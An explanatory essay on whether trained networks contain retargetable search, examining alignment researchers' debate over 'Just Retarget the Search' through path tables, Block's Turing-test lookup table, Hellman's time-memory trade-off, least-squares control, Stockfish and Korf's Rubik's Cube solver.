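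Vendrov also objected on empirical grounds that if training left most weights free, it should be possible to shrink a model such as GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, to a tenth or a hundredth of its size. In 2022 he roughly estimated that performance dropped dramatically when models were shrunk by more than a factor of two. Bushnaq answered that having half of the directions free would already be a lot, and that free directions need not correspond to individual weights. For example, if only the sum of two weights matters, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount has no effect, but deleting either one changes the sum.

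The two sides ended up closer than they began. Wentworth's point that there are general recipes for producing heuristics moved Vendrov substantially towards expecting something like A* inside trained networks. He had already allowed that search might win in randomised mazes, where there are few shortcuts to learn. But he thought the saving from reusing one search for many subproblems was available only to networks that can run the same part repeatedly, which a transformer can't do within a single prediction. (A model that writes out its reasoning gets round this to some extent, because it runs all its layers again for every word.)

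### How quickly a table grows

Even if training favours compact solutions, a table may be compact enough when the range of targets is small. A map with *n* places has only *n* single-place targets, so a table needs at most *n*² entries to cover them from every starting point. The raw path table for a game map with 50,000 free tiles takes up 0.94 GB, which fits easily on a phone.

There are many more possible targets if a target can be a set of places, any one of which will do, such as "the nearest of these three exits". Each place is either in the set or not, so *n* places give 2^*n* sets. A 5 × 5 grid has 25 single-cell targets but 33,554,432 sets, counting the empty one. A table with a move for each combination of set and current cell would have about 839 million entries, and adding one cell to the grid would more than double that.

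A program can answer the same questions with a table of 625 distances, one for each pair of cells. If the set contains four cells at distances of 6, 3, 5 and 4 from the walker, the program looks up the four distances and picks the cell at distance 3. This scan is a small search in the structural sense, so the compactness argument works here. The program avoids storing 839 million entries by making up to 25 comparisons for each question.

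Even for sets, a scan has compact alternatives. Touati and Ollivier's agents, for instance, head for the nearer of two goals without going through the goals one by one, though with some loss of accuracy.

### Block's table of conversations

Philosophers have had a similar argument about intelligence. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that a machine could pass this test without being intelligent. He imagined a team of programmers who list every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour, perhaps using the replies that his Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After each reply from the judge, the machine picks again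 from the conversations that match the whole exchange so far.

The machine can respond sensibly to anything, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance. Its table has the same form as a path table, with the conversation so far in place of the position and target.

The obvious objection to a lookup table is its size. Block considered a test of 100 sentences with 10^15 meaningful possibilities for each, which gives 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Compression helps little, because each added sentence multiplies the number of conversations by 10^15. Making the table a hundred times smaller, as Botea did with game maps, would not make room for even one more sentence.

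Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents were offering a definition of intelligence. He also considered a revised definition that requires an intelligent system to respond sensibly while avoiding this explosion. He thought this revision conceded the main point, because it adds a condition on how the system works inside.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepted most of this but argued that a conversation can test the extra condition. His argument starts from the fact that a machine that can handle less than half of all possible conversations is very unlikely to get 75% right in a long series of randomly chosen ones. With *k* conversations, the chance is below *e*^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. If a machine passes on a modest sample, a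 judge can therefore infer that it would also handle most of the conversations nobody tried.

A machine that relies on memory needs a stored reply for every conversation that could occur, so the storage required grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber estimated, very generously, that the universe can hold at most 10^200 bits. English text carries about one bit of information per character, so the number of possible messages roughly doubles with each character. It passes 10^200 at about 670 characters, which is around 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the estimate were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, the replies to messages of 4,000 characters would exceed the universe's capacity.

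The same reasoning applies to sets of places. A 20 × 20 grid has 2^400 sets of cells, or about 10^120, which is roughly the number of bits the universe can hold by a stricter estimate that Shieber also gives. If a system reliably finds the nearest member of randomly chosen sets on this grid, it can't be looking up a separate answer for each set. Testing many targets can therefore rule out a plain table, even when nobody can look inside the system.

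But ruling out a table doesn't establish search. Shieber is similarly careful about intelligence, claiming only to have answered Block's argument and leaving open whether some other argument shows that the Turing test is insufficient. Block described a machine that would pass the storage test. It simulates a person by computing the paths of all the particles in the person's body. It does this by repeatedly solving the same equations, so a longer conversation needs no larger machine. Block thought that this machine, too, was arguably not intelligent. That is much more debatable than his verdict on the table, but he was right that there are more ways to avoid a huge table than the one people usually have in mind.

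### Trading memory for search

A system can also combine memory and search in almost any proportion. The cryptographer Martin Hellman showed this for a standard code-breaking problem in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* (1980). The task is to find a secret key, among *N* possible keys, that encrypts a known message to a given output. One can try every key, which takes up to *N* steps and almost no memory, or compute the output for every key in advance and store the results, which takes *N* entries and a single lookup.

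Hellman's method stores only the two ends of long chains. As an example, take the rule "square a two-digit number, add 7 and keep the last two digits". Starting from 12 and applying the rule five times gives the chain

12 → 51 → 08 → 71 → 48 → 11.

The program stores the start, 12, and the end, 11, and discards the rest. Suppose it then has to find which number the rule turns into 71. Since 71 isn't the end of the chain, the program applies the rule and gets 48, then applies it again and gets 11, which is the end. It then goes back to 12 and rebuilds the chain until it reaches 71. The number just before 71 is 08, which is the answer. The one stored pair is enough to answer this question for any of the five outputs in the chain.

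The full method uses *m* chains of *t* steps in each table. If a table contains too many chains, they start to run into one another and cover the same numbers. Hellman therefore builds about *t* tables, each with a slightly different version of the function. This gives

- memory: *M* = *m* × *t* stored pairs
- time: *T* = *t* × *t* steps, because each table takes about *t* steps to check
- coverage: *m* × *t* × *t* = *N*, so that the chains contain about as many entries as there are inputs.

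Multiplying *T* by *M*² gives *t*² × *m*²*t*² = (*mt*²)², so *T* × *M*² = *N*². For a function with 10^12 possible inputs, the options include:

| Method | Stored entries | Steps per question |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 10^12 | 1 |
| Chains of 100 steps | 10^10 | 10^4 |
| Chains of 10,000 steps | 10^8 | 10^8 |
| Trying every input | almost none | 10^12 |

These figures ignore constant factors, the chance of failure and the roughly 10^12 steps needed to build the tables. The method can fail because some inputs end up in no chain. In a small test with 1,024 keys, 20 tables of ten chains each covered 81.3% of the keys. Hellman estimated that the method would lower the cost of finding a key for the Data Encryption Standard, a widely used cipher with 56-bit keys, from about $5,000 to about $10. The machine would cost around $4 million and need about a year to prepare the tables.

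All four methods are retargetable in the same way. The intervention is a new output to look for, the range includes every output, and storing extra tables makes the chain methods nearly as reliable as the other two. But the work left for run time varies by a factor of 10^12. This work counts as search in the structural sense because it narrows down the candidates. With 10,000 chains of 10,000 steps in each table, nearly every step rules out 10,000 inputs. Knowing that a method is retargetable therefore doesn't help place it between the two extremes.

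Compactness partly separates search from memory. As the memory shrinks, the amount of searching grows, and for some problems this is unavoidable. *The Function-Inversion Problem* (2018) cites a 1990 proof by Yao that the number of stored bits multiplied by the number of times a method evaluates the function can't be much smaller than *N*, the number of possible inputs. With 10^12 inputs, a method that stores a million bits must therefore evaluate the function at least about a million times. As of 2018, the best known trade-off was still Hellman's, which doesn't come close to that limit.

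Yao's result applies when a method can learn about the function only by evaluating it. A method that can use the function's structure may need much less work. Hellman noted that two other cryptographic problems, knapsack and discrete logarithm, allow better trade-offs than his. In the simplest cases, no trade-off is needed. If the function multiplies by 3 and adds 7, one can subtract 7 and divide by 3, however many inputs there are.

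### Answers from a formula

Least squares is a more useful example of a problem with this kind of structure. Suppose two heaters warm three rooms. Each unit of power from the first heater warms room A by one degree and room C by one degree. Each unit from the second warms rooms B and C by one degree. With settings *x* and *y*, the rooms warm up by *x*, *y* and *x* + *y* degrees. The residents want increases of *a*, *b* and *c*. Two heaters can't satisfy every request for three rooms, so the aim is to make the total squared error as small as possible:

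(*x* − *a*)² + (*y* − *b*)² + (*x* + *y* − *c*)².

At the minimum, a tiny change in either setting makes no difference to the total, which gives the equations 2*x* + *y* = *a* + *c* and *x* + 2*y* = *b* + *c*. The solution is

*x* = (2*a* − *b* + *c*) / 3 and *y* = (2*b* − *a* + *c*) / 3.

If the residents want increases of 3, 6 and 6 degrees, the formula gives *x* = 2 and *y* = 5. The rooms warm by 2, 5 and 7 degrees, so each is one degree off, and no other settings have a smaller total squared error. If they change their request to 3, 0 and 3, the formula gives *x* = 3 and *y* = 0, which meets the request exactly.

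This controller is more retargetable than any of the path tables. Three new numbers redirect it, it has infinitely many targets, and its answer is always the best one available. It is also very compact, with six coefficients. But it never generates candidate settings and compares them, so it doesn't search in the structural sense. A larger version, which takes the heaters' effects as input and derives the formula from them, also works for a new building. It would therefore pass the test of supplying a new map, which distinguished A* from a path table.

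In a comment on Wentworth's post, Sourbut objected to calling such solvers search and described them instead as a powerful heuristic that a search might use. In Sourbut's account, a person facing such a problem recognises its form, remembers the method, judges that it will work and then applies it. A skilled person may get this right at the first attempt and consider only one proposal, but could still have rejected the method, for instance because the problem had too many dimensions. Sourbut counts this weighing of proposals as the search, and the formula on its own doesn't include it.

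In *Selection vs Control*, Demski suspects that guided missiles plan by "explicit formulae rather than any search", though he isn't sure how real missiles work. Such a missile would have a simple model of the world and reason about how to reach its target, but it would not be an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

Wentworth could reply that a least-squares solver is a search in his functional sense, at least if it handles a broad enough range of problems. In the discussion under Vendrov's post, he treats search and optimization as almost the same thing. The compactness argument may then be sound, but it shows only that the network contains a compact, general way of solving problems, not that it contains candidates a researcher could find or a step that evaluates them.

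A better reply is that formulas like this exist only for unusually convenient problems. Demski himself says that the best known way to build very powerful controllers is to put a search inside them. Even a small change to the heating problem can make the formula fail. If the residents ask for increases of 0, 6 and 3 degrees, it gives *x* = −1 and *y* = 5, but a heater can't run at less than zero. The best settings are *x* = 0 and *y* = 4.5. To find them, a program has to work out which heaters to switch off. There are only four combinations with two heaters but more than a million with 20. One common method searches by picking a combination, checking whether changing it would reduce the error, and revising it if so.

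The two heating problems have the same targets, and the same three numbers redirect both controllers, so someone who could only change the request and watch the rooms would see two equally retargetable systems. To predict that one of them probably searches, they would also need to know that the heaters can't cool, and that this rules out a single simple formula. Even then, a trained network might have learned an approximate rule for which heaters to switch off instead of searching.

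## Chess engines whose knowledge serves only winning

A chess engine clearly searches, because programmers wrote the search into it. Stockfish, a free engine far stronger than any human player, examines millions of positions per second and chooses its move by comparing where the possible moves lead. This counts as search under both Hubinger and colleagues' definition and Vendrov's. It is less clear that anyone could easily give Stockfish a different aim, since its developers chose most of its parts because they help it win.

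### What Stockfish adds to a search loop

The basic method is minimax. The program tries each of its legal moves, then each reply, and so on to a fixed depth. An evaluation function scores every position at that depth. The program then works backwards, taking the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's. Suppose it has two moves, A and B, with two replies to each. The replies to A lead to scores of +3 and −9, and the replies to B lead to +1 and −2. The opponent would choose the reply that scores −9 after A and the one that scores −2 after B, so the program plays B.

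Alpha-beta pruning makes the same choice as minimax but scores fewer positions. Once the program has calculated that B is worth −2, it can reject A as soon as it finds the −9, without examining any other replies. The saving depends on examining good moves first. With 30 legal moves in every position, minimax to a depth of eight plies (a ply is one player's move) scores 656 billion positions, while alpha-beta with perfect ordering scores about 1.6 million. Hsu (1999) points out in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that alpha-beta saves nothing if the worst moves come first.

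Stockfish searches much deeper by also skipping moves that merely look unpromising. Its glossary, *General terms*, gives the assumption behind each rule for doing this. Null-move pruning lets a player skip a turn. If the player's position is still good enough to settle the branch, the search of that branch stops, on the assumption that a real move would do at least as well. In positions that already look too bad, futility pruning skips quiet moves (roughly, those that capture nothing and give no check) because they seldom improve a position much. Late move pruning skips all quiet moves after the first few in the program's ordering.

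The Stockfish FAQ reports that deep searches by version 15.1 follow only about 1.5 moves per ply. A search to depth 50 therefore visits about 1.5^50, or 640 million, positions. A search that tried all 30 moves at each ply would reach that number in less than six plies. Skipping moves can hurt play even when the aim is to win, because Stockfish sometimes misses short checkmates that plain minimax would find at a lower depth.

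The evaluation function is a small neural network. The developers trained it on evaluations of millions of positions, each from a search of moderate depth, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*. They scale its scores so that +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. The network replaced a handwritten function that was about 250 Elo points weaker, according to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*. With that gap, the stronger version would earn about 81% of the points in games against the weaker one.

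When only a few pieces are left, Stockfish can consult endgame tables, which store the result of best play. These tables are precomputed, like Botea's path tables, but every entry is about who wins.

Most of these parts carry some assumption about the aim:

| Part | Assumption about the aim |
|---|---|
| Minimax and alpha-beta | None, if one player's gain is the other's loss |
| Move ordering | Moves that help to win come first |
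| Null-move pruning | Having to move is rarely a disadvantage |
| Futility and late move pruning | Quiet moves rarely matter much |
| Learned evaluation | The score predicts winning |
| Endgame tables | Both sides play to win |

Stockfish's development process strengthens the specialisation. Changes must pass Fishtest, which plays versions of the engine against each other, so chess knowledge that seldom helps the engine win tends to stay out. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* gives the example of fortresses, positions where the weaker side has an unbreakable defence. Stockfish can score a fortress as clearly winning until its search reaches the draw. The developers could probably fix this, but fortresses are rare, and detecting them has not added enough strength to justify the extra code.

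### The pawn objection

Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, uses Stockfish as an example in a reply to Wentworth's proposal to "Just Retarget the Search", collected in *All of Mark Xu's Comments + Replies*. Xu asks what would happen if someone redirected Stockfish to "maximize the max number of pawns you ever have". The search loop could take the new goal, but the knowledge that speeds it up is about which moves are likely to win. The endgame tables would be useless, and someone would probably have to recompute them from scratch.

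Xu concludes that the best algorithm for any one objective, given a fixed amount of computation, probably can't be easily retargeted, because its efficiency comes from shortcuts that suit that objective. Equally good shortcuts for a new objective might not exist. If they do, finding them would probably take "an entirely parallel learning process".

Taken literally, the pawn aim needs no search, because a player starts with the maximum of eight pawns and can never gain one. To preserve Xu's point, the aim could be to have as many pawns as possible after move 40, against an opponent who tries to take them. Losing on purpose and reaching a chosen position require different things from the same parts of the engine.

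### Losing on purpose

Putting a minus sign in front of Stockfish's evaluation reverses both players' aims in the search, because one score guides both, so the program chooses its moves as if its opponent were also trying to lose. In the example with moves A and B, the positions after A then score −3 and +9, and those after B score −1 and +2. The opponent still takes the lowest score, which makes A worth −3 and B worth −1, so the program plays B again. To lose against an opponent who plays to win, the program should play A, which leads to the position originally scored −9. To get A, a programmer would leave the evaluation unchanged and make the program take the lowest score on its own turns too.

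Both edits are tiny, but losing to someone who wants to win takes little skill, so success at that would be weak evidence of retargetability. The contest in which both players try to get checkmated is harder, and the endgame tables give wrong results for it. They count a king and queen against a lone king as a win for the queen's side in almost every position, which the minus sign turns into a loss. The correct result is a draw, because the lone king can't checkmate anyone and the player with the queen can easily avoid giving checkmate. Changing signs can't fix this, because the tables assume that both sides tried to win.

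Pruning causes more trouble in losing chess, an established variant in which captures are compulsory and a player wins by getting rid of all their pieces. Futility pruning skips quiet moves on the assumption that they change little, but a quiet move that puts a rook where a pawn can take it may force the capture, and such moves are among the most important in the game. Engines also use quiescence search, which continues past the normal depth through captures until the position calms down. At each step, it lets the player either capture or accept the position as it is, but compulsory capture removes the second option.

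The official Stockfish supports only standard chess and versions with shuffled starting positions. For other variants, the developers point to forks, which are modified copies maintained by other programmers, most notably Fairy-Stockfish. The forks show that people can adapt the engine to other rules, though that takes more than negating its evaluation. Stockfish's rating doesn't show how strong a redirected version would be because, as the developers explain, Elo differences depend on the conditions of the games, including the variant.

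### Keeping pawns

For Xu's aim, a programmer could replace the learned evaluation with a count of the program's own pawns. Alpha-beta would work unchanged, and with the risky pruning rules switched off, the search would find every threat to a pawn within its depth. But in a quiet position where no pawn is about to fall, almost every line would end with the same count, so the count wouldn't help the program choose a move. Playing this game well would require knowing which pawns will be hard to defend in twenty moves' time, which the count doesn't measure.

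The old evaluation contains a lot of long-range knowledge, but some of it is wrong for a player who wants to keep pawns. For instance, it favours promoting a pawn to a queen, which removes a pawn from the board. Even the usual point values for pieces only roughly approximate the chance of winning. *Mating potential* describes engines that have a knight and two pawns against a knight and give up both pawns for the enemy knight, because they are programmed to value a knight at three pawns. This is a mistake even when the goal is to win, since a king and knight against a lone king is a certain draw, and it is a worse mistake when the goal is to keep pawns.

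Xu is right that the engine loses its guide to the new aim, but much of its ability to dominate the board would remain useful. An opponent with only a king left can attack very few pawns, so capturing the opponent's pieces serves both aims. Letting the ordinary engine play until it was far ahead and then switching to the pawn count would probably work quite well, although the engine might sacrifice or promote some pawns before the switch.

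### Reaching a chosen position

Suppose White wants to get certain pieces onto certain squares. The learned evaluation doesn't measure progress towards this, but Wentworth's method of problem relaxation does. If we ignore Black's pieces and anything standing in the way, we can count the moves each piece needs and add them up. From the starting position, a knight needs two moves to reach e5, a rook one to reach a3, and a pawn one to reach a4, which adds up to four. White can do it in four by advancing the pawn, moving the rook behind it and bringing the knight out through f3. Without castling, the true number is never lower than the estimate, because each move shifts only one of White's pieces.

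But the estimate can be badly misleading. Suppose White wants the bishop from c1 on f4, with all eight pawns still on their starting squares. The relaxed count is one move, but White can never reach this position, because the pawns on b2 and d2 shut the bishop in and pawns can't move backwards. The count also omits the opponent, who may capture the knight on its way. Wentworth's examples of relaxation, such as mazes and shopping trips, have no opponent.

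Null-move pruning, which assumes that some legal move is at least as good as passing, can fail here too. Suppose the target gives a square for every piece and pawn White has left, and White must keep the arrangement once it is complete. Any legal move would then spoil the completed arrangement, so passing would be best.

### Deep Blue's fixed features

In Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the division between what people could and couldn't easily change was partly physical. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) attribute Deep Blue's success to a single-chip chess search engine, large-scale parallel computing, search extensions, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. The last two serve winning directly, since grandmasters are normally trying to win.

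The machine had 480 chips, each with its own circuits for generating moves, evaluating positions and controlling the search. In a typical 12-ply search, software on ordinary processors searched the first eight plies, and the chips searched the last four and did the quiescence search. The software examined less than 1% of the positions, though it could follow forcing lines to about 40 plies. Together, the chips examined about 200 million positions per second. Hsu estimates that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do a chip's work on one position.

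The circuits recognised a fixed set of positional features, but software could adjust the weight of each. Hsu wanted this flexibility because Kasparov, level after four games of the first match in 1996, had worked out the machine's weaknesses and won the last two. The team changed the weights between games during the 1997 match. The chips also had a connection through which an external circuit could recognise new features, but the team didn't use it.

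This resembles the successor-feature agents, whose users supply a new list of weights for a fixed set of features. New weights could redirect Deep Blue towards any aim its features could express. For other aims, the team would have needed the external circuit or a new chip. But successor features predict what will happen over the long run, whereas Deep Blue's features describe one position. The designers relied on their knowledge of chess to connect a good position now with a win later. With weights for a new aim, the machine would still search 12 plies, but someone would have to discover which features predict success at that aim.

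Large changes to the weights could also break a shortcut. The chips made a quick estimate of each position and calculated the full score only if the estimate fell within a certain range. If the slower features can normally add at most three pawns, and a position is nine pawns short of what the program needs, the chip can safely skip the full calculation. But if someone gives a slow feature a weight of 50 pawns because it is now the target, the same shortcut may discard the positions that achieve the target.

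### Whether heuristics belong to the goal

Wentworth had already discussed the same problem with Rohin Shah, who doubted that future systems would contain retargetable search. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Shah argued that a trained model can't consider 10^100 plans with only 10^15 operations. It might consider ten plans or a million, but then most of the work is in producing good candidates, and changing the final selection step doesn't change which candidates the model produces.

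Wentworth thought Shah was picturing brute-force search and pointed to A*. Shah replied that retargeting A* means changing both the goal and the heuristic. He considered heuristics "incredibly specific to the setting and goal" and expected more powerful systems to need even more specialised ones. He was unsure how anyone would find the new heuristic, even if they knew exactly which goal they wanted.

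Wentworth answered that relaxation can generate heuristics automatically and that heuristics, such as straight-line distance in a maze, depend mostly on the environment. In his essay on general-purpose search, he explains that problems in the same environment share many constraints, such as the laws of physics or a shortage of time, and that the same few constraints often limit progress whatever the goal. He also counts subgoals useful for many purposes as heuristics of this kind.

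Chess engines support Wentworth on some points and Shah on others. Winning material is a subgoal of the kind Wentworth describes, because it helps a player give checkmate, keep pawns and often reach a chosen position. Null-move pruning also looks like a relaxation, since it drops the rule that players must move, and it carries over to any aim for which moving is rarely a disadvantage. Shah's view fits the learned evaluation and the endgame tables much better. These provide much of the engine's strength, and they depend on what counts as success as well as on how the pieces move.

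Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of goals. A new destination in a maze leaves distance as the measure of progress, whereas the new chess aims change the measure. Leon Lang, summarising Wentworth's essay in a comment, added the qualification that heuristics seem independent of the goal "at least for similar types of goals". With that qualification, Wentworth's claim is plausible for chess too. Stockfish's knowledge helps it win from millions of different positions, but that doesn't show the knowledge would help it pursue a different aim, even from one of those positions.

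Shah then distinguished two designs. In one, a system has a search routine that it calls with different subgoals. In the other, the whole system is a single search with one permanent goal, and Shah saw no reason training wouldn't fill it with heuristics specific to that goal. Wentworth had the first design in mind. He expected the routine to generate its own heuristics or draw on a general library of them, and to call itself on subproblems. Shah accepted that a trained system could have this design, saw no very strong reason why retargeting it would fail, and conceded that his point about efficiency didn't clearly apply. But he still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training and to rely less on search.

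Shah also doubted that someone with full access to an adult's brain could easily retarget its search. Wentworth thought this was basically possible, since people take on all sorts of new tasks at work, though he admitted that people mostly act on stored habits and that a retargeted person would be very different from a normal human.

Stockfish is close to Shah's second design, even though its search is recursive. It evaluates a position by evaluating the positions that follow, and so on down the tree. Each subproblem has a new starting position and a new score to beat, but they all use the same evaluation. A human player may instead ask how to trap the queen and plan for that alone, an example Lang also gives. Wentworth's argument that recursion favours retargetability depends on subproblems having different goals, which they don't in Stockfish's search.

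Training might produce something similar. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero's network represents its own future moves. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* traces this up to seven moves ahead. Jenner thinks the network is unlikely to contain a retargetable search.

### Redirected but weaker

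Redirecting a search is therefore a separate task from keeping it competent. A programmer can redirect Stockfish by replacing its evaluation, which is a small edit if the new aim is easy to score, but restoring its strength requires a new network, new tables and new pruning rules. Whether the engine counts as retargetable depends mainly on how well it must play after the change. A plain alpha-beta search with a pawn count might still beat most people at keeping pawns, because it would overlook nothing for several moves. It would probably lose badly to an engine running on the same computer with knowledge developed for that game. Like Xu's argument, this is a prediction from how the parts work, not a measured result.

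Developers can use a general method to give a chess engine knowledge for a new aim. They score positions with a moderately deep search for that aim, train a network to predict the scores, put the network into the search and repeat. This method would work for many aims, which supports Wentworth's claim that general methods for generating heuristics exist. But it runs before the game and takes a lot of computation, so it is much closer to Xu's parallel learning process than to changing an input.

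Xu and Daniel Kokotajlo, another alignment researcher, also debated how much the loss matters. Kokotajlo argued that a system with general intelligence must be good at adapting to new tasks, so its methods can't be as specialised as Stockfish's. Xu answered that people are general too, yet they are far better at some tasks than others and build specialised tools for much of what they do. Kokotajlo was willing to accept a redirected AI that pursued human values inefficiently, because he didn't expect competition to be fierce enough for the inefficiency to matter. Xu thought it would matter even under moderate competition, since good heuristics multiply a system's speed. He compared the gap to one side having only support vector machines, an older learning method, while the other has the method that trains modern neural networks.

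Evan Murphy, who also replied to Xu, suggested a use for such a search that doesn't require redirecting the finished system. If researchers could detect the search and read its target, they could restart training with changes and check again, perhaps long before training was complete. Wentworth's proposal in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* is similar in that he expects to retarget the search repeatedly during training, to prevent a misaligned system from forming in the meantime. Judging by the chess engines, redirecting a network early could have a second advantage, because the network could learn its later heuristics for the new target.

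## A Rubik's Cube solver built for one goal position

Stockfish has assumptions about winning in so many of its parts that it is hard to say exactly how much work it would take to give it a new aim. A Rubik's Cube solver from the 1990s is easier to analyze, because only its goal test and three tables of numbers depend on the goal. *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases* (Korf, 1997) describes the program, which was apparently the first to find shortest solutions to randomly scrambled cubes.

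### How the tables guide the search

The cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 positions. A move turns one of the six faces by a quarter, a half or three quarters, so there are 18 possible moves. Turning the same face twice in a row is redundant, and turning two opposite faces gives the same result in either order. The program skips these duplicates, which leaves an average of about 13.35 moves at each step. Most scrambled cubes need around 18 moves, and there are about 2.5 × 10^20 sequences of that length. Korf's workstation examined 700,000 positions per second, so trying them all would have taken about 11 million years.

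A* would run out of memory on this problem because it stores every partial route. Korf used iterative-deepening A*, which follows one route at a time and sets a bound on its length. The program scores each position as A* does, by adding the moves made to the estimated moves remaining, and abandons it if the score exceeds the bound. If the program finds no solution, it raises the bound to the lowest score that exceeded it and starts again. As with A*, the first solution found is a shortest one if the estimates are never too high.

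The estimates come from pattern databases, which are tables of exact distances for a simplified version of the puzzle. Korf's largest table covers only the eight corner pieces and gives the minimum number of moves needed to solve them. The corners have 8! × 3^7 = 88,179,840 arrangements, because there are 8! ways to place them and the twists of seven corners determine the twist of the eighth. The program fills in the table by working backwards from the solved cube, marking the arrangements one move away, then those two moves away, and so on up to 11. Two more tables each cover six of the twelve edge pieces and have 42,577,920 entries.

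Using the number of moves needed to solve the corners as an estimate for the whole cube is an example of Wentworth's problem relaxation. Solving the whole cube takes at least as many moves as solving its corners, so the estimate is never too high. The program uses the largest of its three estimates. Their sum could be too high, because one move shifts four corners and four edges at once.

The estimates average only 8.9 moves, but they save a lot of work. If the bound is 18 and the corners still need 11 moves after the program has made 8, it can drop that position and everything beyond it. Korf tested the program on ten random cubes. One needed 16 moves, three needed 17 and six needed 18. The program searched 3.7 billion positions in about an hour and a half to solve the easiest, and just over a trillion in about 17 days to solve the hardest. Korf estimated that an 18-move cube would take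 more than 250 years with a simpler heuristic that considers each edge piece separately.

Larger tables reduce the search further. Korf proposed that the number of positions examined is roughly the number of possible positions divided by the number of table entries. For his tables, this predicts 250 billion positions per cube, and the measured average was 353 billion. Grumser (2022), in a thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, found that the relation still held with nearly a terabyte of tables. Like Hellman's chains, the tables use memory to reduce search, but every entry is a distance to the solved cube.

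### Changing the goal test alone

If someone edits only the goal test to reach a different position, the tables still give distances to the solved cube. The program then abandons positions for being far from the solved cube, even if they are close to the new goal.

A row of seven positions, numbered 0 to 6, shows the effect. Each move goes one position left or right. Position 0 is the solved state, so each position's distance in the table equals its number. The search starts at 3, and the new target is 6, three moves to the right.

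| Bound | What happens to the left | What happens to the right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Reaches 0 | Abandons 4, since 1 + 4 = 5 |
| 5 | Reaches 0 | Reaches 4, abandons 5, since 2 + 5 = 7 |
| 7 | Reaches 0 | Reaches 5, abandons 6, since 3 + 6 = 9 |
| 9 | Reaches 0 | Reaches 6 |

The program would have found the target at the first bound if its table had held distances to position 6. With the old table, it first goes all the way to the old target and abandons the only route to the new one after a single step. It reaches the new target only when the bound is 9. No two positions in the row are more than 6 moves apart, so a programmer could reasonably have told it to stop at a bound of 6, and it would then have reported that no route exists.

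The same thing happens on the cube at a much larger scale. A typical new target has a table estimate of about 9. If it is 18 moves from the start, those moves plus the estimate total 27, so the program abandons every route to it until the bound reaches 27. Korf believed that no cube needs more than 20 moves, and *CubeBench* (2025), a benchmark based on the puzzle, gives this as an established fact. A program that therefore stopped at a bound of 20 would never find the new target.

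Without that limit, it would eventually reach the goal, but the tables would make it slower than a program with no tables. In Korf's experiments, a complete search to a bound of 17 examined about 90 times as many positions as a search without tables to a depth of 8, which is the bound minus the average estimate. If the same ratio holds, a search to a bound of 27 would take roughly a billion years, compared with 11 million for a search without tables to a depth of 18.

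Another small edit would make the estimates valid again, but it would barely help. The program could treat the solved cube like a landmark on a game map, look up the target's entry once, and use the difference between that entry and the current position's as the estimate. Most entries are close to the average, so the difference is usually small. If the corners need nine moves to solve in both positions, for example, the corner estimate is zero.

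The obvious remedy is to rebuild the tables by counting backward from the new target. Korf's three tables took about an hour to build, much less than a search of several days. Rebuilding them requires no new knowledge about the puzzle, whereas a new aim in chess might. Finer tables and tables for other puzzles can take longer to build. Larsen, Burns and colleagues (2010) note in *Searching Without a Heuristic* that a pattern database may take hours to compute and usually makes sense only if all the problems share one goal.

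If the goal changes often, a program can compute only the table entries it needs, by running a smaller search on the simplified puzzle whenever it needs an estimate. In *Hierarchical Heuristic Search Revisited*, Holte, Grajkowski and Tanner (2005) found that this method could solve a single problem up to a hundred times faster than a full table could be built. It makes the solver retargetable by replacing stored distances with more search.

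### Relabelling the cube

Changing the stickers redirects Korf's solver with much less work, and leaves the goal test and the tables unchanged. We resticker a cube in the target position so that it looks solved, then give every piece of the starting cube the same new stickers as its counterpart. The starting cube now looks like some other scrambled position, and the moves that solve that position will take the original cube from the start to the target. This works because a turn moves whatever pieces are in a face, regardless of their colours.

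*Diffusion Models for Cayley Graphs* (Douglas and Fraser-Taliente, 2025) expresses the trick in algebra. Each position is named by a sequence of moves that produces it from the solved cube. If *s* is the start and *g* is the target, the relabelled start is *g*⁻¹*s*, where *g*⁻¹ is the sequence that undoes *g*, with each move reversed and the last one first. If some moves *m* solve the relabelled start, *g*⁻¹*sm* is the solved cube, so *sm* = *g*.

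For example, let R, U and F be clockwise quarter turns of the right, upper and front faces, and let a prime denote the reverse turn.

| Step | Moves |
|---|---|
| Start, *s* | R U |
| Target, *g* | R F |
| Undoing the target, *g*⁻¹ | F′ R′ |
| Relabelled start, *g*⁻¹*s* | F′ R′ R U = F′ U |
| The solver's answer | U′ F |
| The answer played from the start | R U U′ F = R F |

The answer takes two moves. Solving the starting cube and then scrambling it into the target would take four moves, U′ R′ R F, and pass through the solved position unnecessarily.

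The relabelled start is an ordinary cube position, so the tables are correct for it and the solver finds a shortest route as efficiently as usual. Any of the 4.3 × 10^19 positions can be the target. The intervention only renames the stickers on the 20 movable pieces and doesn't supply any part of the plan.

No comparably small edit to the tables would do the same. A corner table built for a new target contains the same numbers as the old one in a different order. Unless the target's corners are already solved, all 88 million entries move, although many places end up with the same number as before. Renaming the pieces before each lookup has the same effect as rearranging the whole table.

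In *Dual Lookups in Pattern Databases* (2005), Felner, Zahavi and colleagues used a similar renaming for a different purpose. Each of Korf's edge tables gives the distance for six particular pieces. By renaming pieces, the researchers could also use the same table to look up a distance for whichever six pieces currently occupied the home places of the original six. On Korf's ten cubes, the extra estimates reduced the average search from 353 billion positions to 253 billion without any new tables.

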